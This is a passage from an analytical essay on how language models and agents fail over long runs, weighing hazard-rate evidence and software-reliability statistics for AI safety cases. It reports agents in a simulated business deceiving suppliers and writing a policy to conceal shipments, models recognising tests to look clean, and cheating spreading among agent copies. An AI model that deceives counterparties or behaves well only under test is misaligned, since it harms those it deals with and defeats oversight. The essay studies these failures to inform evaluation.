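The hazards of one endless run add up to infinity if they rise or hold steady above zero, but their sum is finite if they fall fast enough. Evidence about how they change has to come from long runs.

### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

The best-known argument that language models must fail in long runs assumes a constant hazard. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made it in a 2023 talk that included a slide entitled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.) If every token has a chance e of taking the text off course, a text of n tokens is correct with probability

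(1 − e)^n.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, works out what this implies. With e at 1 percent, the chance of a correct text halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1 percent it halves about every 700. By the same formula, small gains in accuracy per step greatly extend the length of task a model can finish, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy raises the length at which half of all attempts succeed from 69 steps to 693.

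Miranda does not dispute the algebra but says it assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a text that has gone wrong never recovers. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The argument still works without independence, though, if the chance of an error at each token has a fixed lower bound, as in the proof that every string appears. The assumption that errors are permanent is much harder to defend. Sawtell-Rickson gave a small Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", and it continued, "Wait, no that's not true", before naming the right company, though not every time. Sawtell-Rickson adds that errors would also accumulate in the systems LeCun favours, which predict how the world will change.

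Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on course and off course. Suppose a text on course goes wrong with probability e at each token, and a text off course recovers with probability r. In the long run, the chance of being on course is then

r / (e + r).

With e at 1 percent and r at 10 percent, that is about 91 percent, and it doesn't fall as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests testing which formula better fits systems that pair a language model with a checker, such as Lean's, which can reject a bad step so that the model tries again.

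Recovering from an error can save the final answer, but it doesn't undo a harmful act. In the same example, the chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an error is still 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. That hardly matters if the text is a draft proof and only the finished version counts. But if one of the errors was a command that deleted a database, recognizing the mistake later won't restore the data. The first such act violates the specification, so LeCun's formula applies with e as the chance of such an act. A checker helps only if it examines the command before the computer runs it.

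### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on software and research tasks and records how often AI agents complete the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fit METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, so every agent has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

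If an agent's failure rate stays constant during a run, the task length it can complete 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times the length it can complete half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

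S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the timescale, and k determines how the hazard changes during a run. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord estimates that k is about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people, so both seemed to become less likely to fail the longer they had been working.

On a Weibull curve, the hazard falls too slowly to prevent eventual failure. The total hazard up to time t is (t/s)^k, which grows without limit for any positive k, even 0.37, so the chance of avoiding failure falls to zero. The chance of success on METR's own curve also falls to zero. Fitting either curve therefore assumes eventual failure, and results from tasks of a few minutes or hours can't confirm that assumption.

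It's also doubtful that the hazard falls at all. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve would look much the same if every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others. The average hazard then seems to fall even though no task's hazard does, as with repeated attempts on a mixed set of prompts. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but unequal hazards, the fitted Weibull curve had a k of 0.53. Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote that differences between tasks might explain the curve.

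Running the same task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard Z per minute, an agent completes t minutes of it with probability e^(−Zt). Two independent attempts both succeed with probability e^(−2Zt), which is also the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long with the same hazard. So if each task has a constant hazard, the rate of double successes on 30-minute tasks should match the rate of single successes on 60-minute tasks. More generally, the double-success rate should match the single-success rate at 2^(1/k) times the length, so we can estimate k from the gap between the two curves. If k is 2, the double-success rate at 30 minutes should match the single-success rate at about 42 minutes.

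Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, which included o3 and GPT-5, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data set, Zhao could do the same test, which compares runs from different batches, on five strong models, and three of them gave the same result. But the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had actually timed people.

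Even the stronger result has another possible explanation. If a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent, k would come out above 1 even if no agent got worse as it worked. Zhao says settling this would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment in which only the length varied. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its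 runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. With more errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a perfect history, but they too became less accurate when the history was full of mistakes. This may be because language models are trained to continue a text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a list of wrong sums.

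Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models that worked through each turn in writing were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers in the context were wrong as when all were correct. Deleting old turns from the context also helped, but telling models to check their answers only partly fixed the problem. In a separate test of how many additions a model could do in one response with at least 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Much stronger models have since overtaken both.

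This effect cannot make a first error more likely, because it requires the model to read its own earlier errors. It matters for misbehaviour when a specification allows small mistakes but forbids serious ones. An agent might then fill its context with small mistakes, each of which makes a serious one more likely.

Quality also declines in long free writing. In their 2026 study of sampling rules, Roush and colleagues disabled the end token and had ten open models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, write 16,000 tokens each. Another model graded passages at intervals through the text on a scale of 1 to 10. At a temperature of 1, the fiction's scores fell from about 5 to about 2.5.

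Roush and colleagues suggest that small sampling errors accumulate and gradually push the text away from the training data. I find that only partly convincing for ordinary temperatures. At a temperature of 1, top-k typically kept about 50 candidate tokens and the strictest rule kept one, yet the texts declined to about the same level under both. The experiment also forced models to continue past the point where they would normally have stopped, and a finished story is hard to continue well. A dull passage isn't necessarily misbehaviour, so falling grades don't translate into a failure rate.

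### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench comes closer to a long deployment. In the original version (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine. It found suppliers, ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it could also keep notes.

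The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it tried to stock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived, announced that the business was closing and, when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, tried to contact the FBI. Every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the context filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

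The current version runs for a full simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. That is far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, but an agent that stopped trading early in most of its runs could hardly average $15,515.

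Deception is now a more prominent kind of failure. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to conceal duplicate shipments. If the specification forbids deceiving suppliers, these agents broke it within a year. But nothing suggests that they did so because they had run for a long time, and GPT-6 Sol was also the second most profitable model on the benchmark.

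None of these results shows how the failure rate changes over time. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, lists similar simulations of online shops and a supermarket, and notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. To estimate the failure rate over time, someone would have to record when each run first broke a stated rule.

### A million steps without an error

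A long run can also have a very low failure rate per step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model even then, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575, and the system made every one correctly.

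It did this by never letting the model have a long run. Each call to the model covered a single move, and the prompt contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes, with k set to 3. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, which is the worst case, the chance that the wrong one wins is

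1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

If the model is wrong once in a thousand tries and k is 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1 percent. Without voting, the model would make over a thousand errors on average.

Voting helps only if separate runs don't make errors on the same move. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because about one in ten very long answers was wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

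The margin k has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves, as with the independent safety checks described earlier. With an error rate of one in a thousand, raising k to 8 by the trillionth move would keep the hazard at roughly 1/(t+1)². When the hazard follows that formula, at least half of all endless runs never fail.

The Tower of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method. Meyerson and colleagues could break it into small moves in advance, and a short description of the position contained everything the next call needed. Each move had one right answer, so a program could count identical votes. Nothing happened outside the computer until the votes were counted. An agent negotiating with suppliers has none of these advantages.

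The method fails on some puzzles that look just as mechanical. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two equal rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves, the model o4-mini solved 76 percent of puzzles by voting on each move. With 12 pieces it solved 16 percent, and with 13 it solved none.

Most moves in these puzzles were easy, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time, and voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the right answer has a 40 percent chance and one wrong answer has 60 percent, the right answer wins the vote about 23 percent of the time when the winner must lead by 3 votes (k = 3), and less than 2 percent of the time when k is 10. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model look eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed, which raised the success rate with 13 pieces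 to 76 percent. The hard moves also differed between models, so voting among several models might work where repeated votes by one model fail.

### Asking a language model to be yes

A language model that repeated one word for ever would do the same job as yes. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" for ever. It typically repeated the word a few hundred times and then produced other text, mostly nonsense but sometimes passages copied word for word from its training data. The floor on token probabilities guarantees that a model under full sampling will eventually stop repeating, but it doesn't explain why the model stops so soon.

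Itay Yona and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025. Many models pay unusually heavy attention to the first token of a text. An early layer identifies this token because the token can attend only to itself. Deep in a long row of "poem", attention averages over hundreds of nearly identical tokens, so the result is almost the same as attending to one. The network then treats later copies as if each were the start of a text, which disrupts the layers that follow. This disruption grows as the row gets longer. In yes, by contrast, the billionth pass through the loop is the same as the first. Yona and colleagues also proposed a patch to the network that prevents the fault.

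More recent tests use tasks slightly harder than repeating a word. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-5, to apply one simple operation N times, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. If errors were independent and equally likely at every position, the share of perfect answers would fall exponentially with N. It fell faster than that on all 19 curves they measured. The share stayed high for short strings, then collapsed at a length that ranged from 7 to 344, depending on the model and the task.

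One formula that fits Hou and colleagues' data gives the share of perfect answers at length N as exp(−βNα^(N−1)), where β is the basic error rate and α measures how errors build up. With illustrative values of 0.0001 for β and 1.05 for α, about 95 percent of answers are perfect at length 50, 29 percent at length 100 and one in two billion at length 150. But Hou and colleagues compared separate problems of different lengths, so we can't tell from their curves whether errors became more common towards the end of each answer or whether long problems were harder from the first letter.

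The nearest recent equivalent of yes is a counting task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026). A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and had to begin each reply with the number of records so far. The count was never wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 replies. In the same runs, the hazard of a mistake in spotting repeated records rose from about 0.2 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. Part of the increase came from the design, because repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late. But the model also mistook new records for repeats 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. The hazard of one kind of error can therefore rise during a run while another kind does not appear at all.

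The previously perfect count went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The yes program can't fail this way because it reads no input while it runs.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by getting stuck in a loop. Greedy decoding makes this common, as the earlier results on mathematics problems showed. With full sampling, a model can eventually leave the loop, but if each token has only a one-in-ten-million chance of breaking it, the wait averages ten million tokens. Truncated sampling can make leaving the loop impossible by excluding every token that would break it. The breakdowns in Vending-Bench were looser loops, in which the agent kept returning to the same imaginary emergency.

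Whether a loop counts as misbehaviour depends on the specification. A program running a shop fails at its job if it gets stuck in a loop, but if the only rule is "never delete the database", repeating apologies forever would not break it.

### Drift in agents that keep memories

An agent that works for months has to keep notes, because its context can't hold everything it has done. The notes shape what it does next, including what it writes in later notes. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen's argument about self-modifying machines applies here in a milder form, with selection acting on notes and habits instead of machine parts.

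Serval's experiment demonstrates the point about memory on a small scale. At around step 100, Serval changed the count in one of the model's past replies to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. The task was the same and the model could add one as well as before, so the error came only from its starting point. Grok 4.7's written policy of concealing duplicate shipments is more worrying, because an agent that consults such a policy can repeat the deception without having to come up with it again.

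Suppose harmful notes enter an agent's memory at an average rate of one every hundred days and nothing removes them. If each note adds the same small amount to the daily hazard, the hazard keeps rising for as long as the agent runs. If a daily review instead has a 10 percent chance of finding and deleting each harmful note, the average number of harmful notes levels off at about 0.1, and the hazard levels off with it. Failure is still almost sure in an endless run, but it takes much longer on average. The reviews would have to keep improving to change that.

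Selection can spread a bad habit faster than accident can. A company might run many copies of an agent and regularly replace the least profitable with copies of the most profitable, including their notes. If copies that cheat suppliers are 1 percent more successful in each round, cheating that starts in one copy in a million will spread to half of them in about 1,400 rounds. If audits remove slightly more than 1 percent of the cheating copies in each round, the habit will die out instead. The audits don't have to catch every case, but they must outweigh the advantage that cheating brings, and they may miss a habit that is hard to detect.

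Operators can also counter drift by keeping the model's weights fixed and wiping its memory every night, much as a restart clears an ageing program, but the agent then can't remember its customers' names from one day to the next. Another method is to keep giving the agent the correct information. When Serval put the correct count before each message, all 20 corrupted runs returned to that count within two steps.

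That reminder came from a program that had the right answer, and an operator often won't have one for an agent's notes about customers and half-finished work. Reminders can also cause errors. When Serval repeated the ledger's rules before every record, the model made a mistake about repeated records within 25 steps in every run. Giving the model a list of the records it had already seen reduced those mistakes but made the count go wrong in all 20 runs.

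## What a record without failures can show

Suppose an observer can't read a program's code and knows only that it has run many times without misbehaving. The record can show that failures are rare but not that they are impossible, because a program with a tiny failure rate would very probably have produced the same record. The observer's beliefs about an endless run should therefore depend partly on what they believed before the first run.

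### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a run fails, and suppose that it is the same for every run and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)^n. If p is so large that this chance is below 5 percent, a clean record would have taken a lot of luck, and statisticians exclude that value "with 95 percent confidence". The borderline value solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

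because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent, and after a million it is about three in a million. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that is based on the same calculation. According to the table, claiming that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands requires 30,000 demands without a failure for 95 percent confidence, or 46,000 for 99 percent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends such testing but also states that the testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

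The 95 percent means that if p were above the bound, a record this long without failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that p lies below the bound. To calculate that probability, the observer also needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely they considered each value of p before seeing the record.

### How long the testing would take

A common requirement in civil aviation is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000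 years for a single running copy.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement ten times as strict, a 10^−9 chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met it would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten.

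Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent over six recorded stages of debugging. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Faults that often cause failures tend to be found early, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

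Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish that a particular set of versions is independent enough, because a rare joint failure takes as long to observe as any other failure that rare.

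Systems that seldom have to act are easier to test. One proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion demands without a failure, which a hundred computers could simulate in about five weeks if each handled ten a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their earlier paper, accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checking program recognises every wrong answer. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

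### Laplace's rule of succession

An observer who knows nothing about p might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This starting belief is called a uniform prior, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in the eighteenth century. Averaged over all values of p, the chance of n clean runs is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same formula, the chance of n + m clean runs is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the chance that the next m runs are clean, given that the first n were:

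(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 999 clean runs, the next one has a 99.9 percent chance of being clean. The next 1,000 have only a 50 percent chance of all being clean, and the next million about 0.1 percent. As the number of future runs grows, the chance falls toward zero. An observer who starts with this prior is therefore certain that the program will eventually fail, even after 10^18 clean runs. Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result for running time. With no prior knowledge, an observer needs a billion clean hours to give the program an even chance of running another billion without failure.

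The certainty of failure comes from the prior, not from the record. Before the first run, the observer gave m clean runs a probability of 1/(m + 1), which tends to zero as m grows. This is because a uniform prior on the failure rate p from 0 to 1 gives the single point p = 0 a probability of zero, and any constant failure rate above zero eventually leads to failure. Other smooth priors have the same effect, even if they strongly favour small values of p. So an observer who cites Laplace's rule as evidence that every program must fail has assumed the conclusion.

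The rule handles general laws badly. Augustus De Morgan calculated in 1847 that if the first 100 instances fit a pattern and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest fitting it. He explained that the rule leaves out everything else people know, such as that nature tends to be regular. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad published a similar result for finite populations. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) reports that the statistician Harold Jeffreys later called this result "preposterous", since it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

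### Giving perfection a chance

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had proposed a remedy between 1919 and 1923, which was to give the general law itself some probability at the start. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a formula in 1932. Let k be the prior probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it never fails, and spread the rest of the belief evenly over all failure rates. A perfect program is certain to produce n clean runs, while an imperfect one does so with probability 1/(n + 1). By Bayes's theorem, the probability of perfection after n clean runs is

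k / (k + (1 − k)/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)k / (nk + 1).

If k is 10 percent, 999 clean runs raise it to 100/100.9, or about 99.1 percent. Other starting points give:

| Prior probability of perfection | After 999 clean runs | After 999,999 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 91.0% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer's forecasts also change. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) shows that if k is one half, the chance that the next run fails is 1/(n + 2)², rather than the 1/(n + 2) of Laplace's rule. For step t, these chances are 1/(t + 1)² and 1/(t + 1), the hazards of two programs described earlier. The program with hazard 1/(t + 1) is certain to fail. The one with hazard 1/(t + 1)² has a 50 percent chance of never failing, the same probability that the observer gave to perfection at the start.

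### Why 99 percent may be far too high

The jump from 10 to 99 percent depends on the uniform prior for imperfect programs, which assumes that half of them fail on more than half of their runs. A clean record quickly eliminates such programs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that a seemingly pessimistic prior can lead to optimistic conclusions in this way.

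Any faults left in tested software are likely to be rare. Suppose every imperfect program fails once in 10,000 runs. About 90 percent of imperfect programs would then complete 999 runs without failing, so such a record would raise the probability that a program is perfect only from 10 to 10.9 percent.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest assigning all the probability of imperfection to the single failure rate that gives the most pessimistic forecast. If the probability of perfection starts at 50 percent, then after a year without failures, the chance that the next year will also be free of them is at least 83 percent, provided usage stays the same. If it starts at 10 percent, the lower bound is only 48 percent, whereas the uniform prior gives 99.6 percent after 999 clean runs.

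If imperfect programs all fail at rate q, the chance of n clean runs, before any testing, is

k + (1 − k)(1 − q)^n,

which never falls below k, however large n is. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this explains how aviation regulators can sensibly approve software that nobody has tested for long enough. Test flights might number 1,000, while all the aircraft of one type might make 10^8 to 10^9 flights. But regulators need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and that period's record then supports the next six months of a larger one. Under Laplace's rule, each doubling of the total number of flights would have only about an even chance of being free of failures, and ten doublings in a row about one chance in a thousand. A high probability of perfection prevents the losses from building up like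 this.

### What could justify the prior

The observer needs a reason other than the clean record to give perfection a substantial probability in the first place. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls a component "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough, and engineers have analysed it well enough, that it might never fail however long it runs. Its example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. Its designers had to show only that the system would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup does much less and doesn't depend on software, so a claim that its design has no faults is at least believable.

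For software, Littlewood and Rushby would accept as evidence a formal proof together with good reason to think the specification captures what matters. The short proof about yes is evidence of this type, and anyone who has followed it can start with a high k before watching any runs. An observer who can't read code might rely on the word of several people who have checked it.

A developer's history is weaker evidence. If a company's last ten products were all faultless, Laplace's rule gives the next one an 11/12 probability of being faultless too. But nobody can be sure that the ten were faultless, as Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge, or that the new product resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Such a record would help observers choose k.

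If a language model draws from all its tokens, sampling never ends, and the specification forbids some string in every context, then the model's probability of perfection, k, must be zero. This is because softmax keeps every token's probability above a positive floor, which makes the failure rate greater than zero. A billion clean responses would show that the rate is low, but they wouldn't refute that proof. In this case, the observer has good reason to be certain that the model will eventually fail.

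With truncated sampling, it is reasonable to assign some probability to the model never producing the forbidden string, because the sampling rule may exclude that string in every context the model can reach. If a grammar allows only harmless outputs, that probability can be almost as high as for the yes program. The observer needs to know which sampling rule the operator uses, and a record of outputs may not show this.

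### Is zero a probability?

Some people object that nothing in the real world should be given a probability of exactly zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and truths, since no evidence can change a belief held with complete certainty. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

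The objection confuses the failure rate with the observer's belief about it. An observer who gives perfection a probability of 10 percent isn't certain either way, and a single failure would reduce that probability to zero. With k at one half, the probability of perfection after n clean runs is (n + 1)/(n + 2). *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) points out that this never reaches one. The uniform prior does break Cromwell's rule, because it gives perfection a probability of zero, which no number of clean runs can raise.

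The objection has more force against physical machines. Hardware faults give a real computer running yes a small failure rate, so an observer should put the 10 percent near zero instead of exactly at zero. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for this too. At a rate of one failure in 10^15 runs, the probability that a million runs are all clean is 99.9999999 percent. The difference between that rate and zero matters only over extremely long periods, but an endless series of runs at that rate would almost surely include a failure.

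Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a long-run frequency of zero is compatible with infinitely many exceptions. For example, a program that misbehaved at every prime-numbered step would have a long-run failure rate of zero, because the share of numbers that are prime approaches zero as the count grows. Perfection therefore has to mean that the program never fails.

### Can software fail at random?

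All these calculations treat failures as chance events, although a deterministic program either has a fault or doesn't. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* justifies this by comparing the program to an urn that holds a ball for every run the program might have, white if the run succeeds and black if it fails. The colours are fixed, but the draw is random because, as Ladkin and colleagues explain, the inputs can be random even if the program isn't.

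For the comparison to hold, whoever draws a ball must put it back and stir, so that the chances stay the same. The program must likewise start every run in the same state. An agent that keeps notes between runs doesn't, so its chance of failing can change. Somebody must also record the colours correctly. In the chapter's example, a blind person calls out "white" or "black" at random, so the reports contain no information about the urn.

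The yes program receives no input, so on perfect hardware every run produces the same output. Watching a thousand runs of a million lines each gives no more information about the code than watching one. The first run shows how the program behaves for a million lines, and the other 999 test only the hardware. None of them covers line 1,000,001, so a program that prints "n" at line 10^18 would look just like yes for decades.

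### Records that don't match the future

For the same reason, many short runs can't replace a single long run unless the hazard is constant. Suppose engineers had tested 10,000 of the Boeing 787's generator control units for 100 days each. The units would have run for a total of about 2,700 years without this failure, yet each would still have been due to fail after 248 days. If failures depended on running time, Butler and Finelli's 114 years of testing on 10,000 copies couldn't replace 1.14 million years of testing on one.

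Steps within a single run are even less like draws from an urn. The program that compares two kinds of prime prints "y" more than 23 billion times before its first "n". Just before that "n", an observer who had started by giving the program an even chance of being perfect, and who applied Haldane's formula, would put the chance of a fault at about one in 23 billion. The arithmetic would be correct, but the program's successive outputs aren't independent trials with a constant chance of failure.

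Future users may also do things that testers didn't. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in a different one. Repetition also weakens a record, since a thousand tests that make small changes to the same ten requests may provide little more evidence than ten tests.

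Missed failures weaken the bound: if checkers notice only a share d of failures, the rule of three gives 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning caught 84 percent of cases, so if it flagged nothing in n runs, the bound would be about 3.6/n. Missed failures mattered more in the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed in 2026. All of them had seemed clean before the review, so the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 2 in 100,000, half the rate the review found.

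### Systems that recognise a test

A program can also behave well because it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have added to the clean record without showing how much the cars polluted on the road.

A language model doesn't need special code to recognise a test, since the text of a test may differ from the text of real requests. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tests and never misbehaves when it does. Then only one test in a hundred provides evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate there grows from 3/n to 300/n. If the model recognises every test, clean tests can't limit that rate, however many there are. Testers can make tests more realistic, but to calculate a bound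 they would have to know how often the model still recognises a test. Records from real use avoid this problem, though any failures in them have already affected somebody.

### Building a safety case for an AI system

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a chatbot's safety case, collecting enough runs is easier than checking them for failures. A service that gives a billion responses a day would need only three days without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a billion. An aircraft computer would need hundreds of thousands of years without a failure to support the same rate per hour. But it is difficult to establish that all three billion chatbot responses were free of failures, because automatic judges, as described earlier, raise false alarms and miss some failures.

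Agents that work for long periods are harder to test. To support a failure rate below one in 10,000 per month, a company would need 30,000 month-long runs without a failure. It could do these runs all at once, but they would provide no evidence about an agent's second month.

Littlewood and Rushby's analysis suggests relying on a record for the model and on a proof for something simpler. They consider systems with two parts, in which a disaster happens only if both fail. If the complicated part fails on a fraction a of demands, and the simple part has a probability b of being imperfect, then the chance of disaster on a given demand is at most

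a × b.

The calculation uses the cautious assumption that the simple part, if imperfect, fails whenever the complicated part does. Assessors can estimate a by testing, and can use analysis and proof to support a low value for b. They rarely know either number exactly, and their uncertainties about the two may be related, which makes the combined figure harder to calculate.

Suppose an agent can reach a database only through a small program, or gate, that refuses every command to delete it. If the agent's model produces such a command on one task in 1,000, and the gate has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the chance of a deletion on any one task is at most one in 100,000. In an endless run, an unrestricted model will almost surely write the command repeatedly. But the chance that the gate's design never lets one through is still at least 99 percent, because a perfect gate blocks every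 such command, however many the model writes. The gate protects only against actions that its specification forbids, and "don't mislead the customer" is much harder to specify than "don't delete the database".
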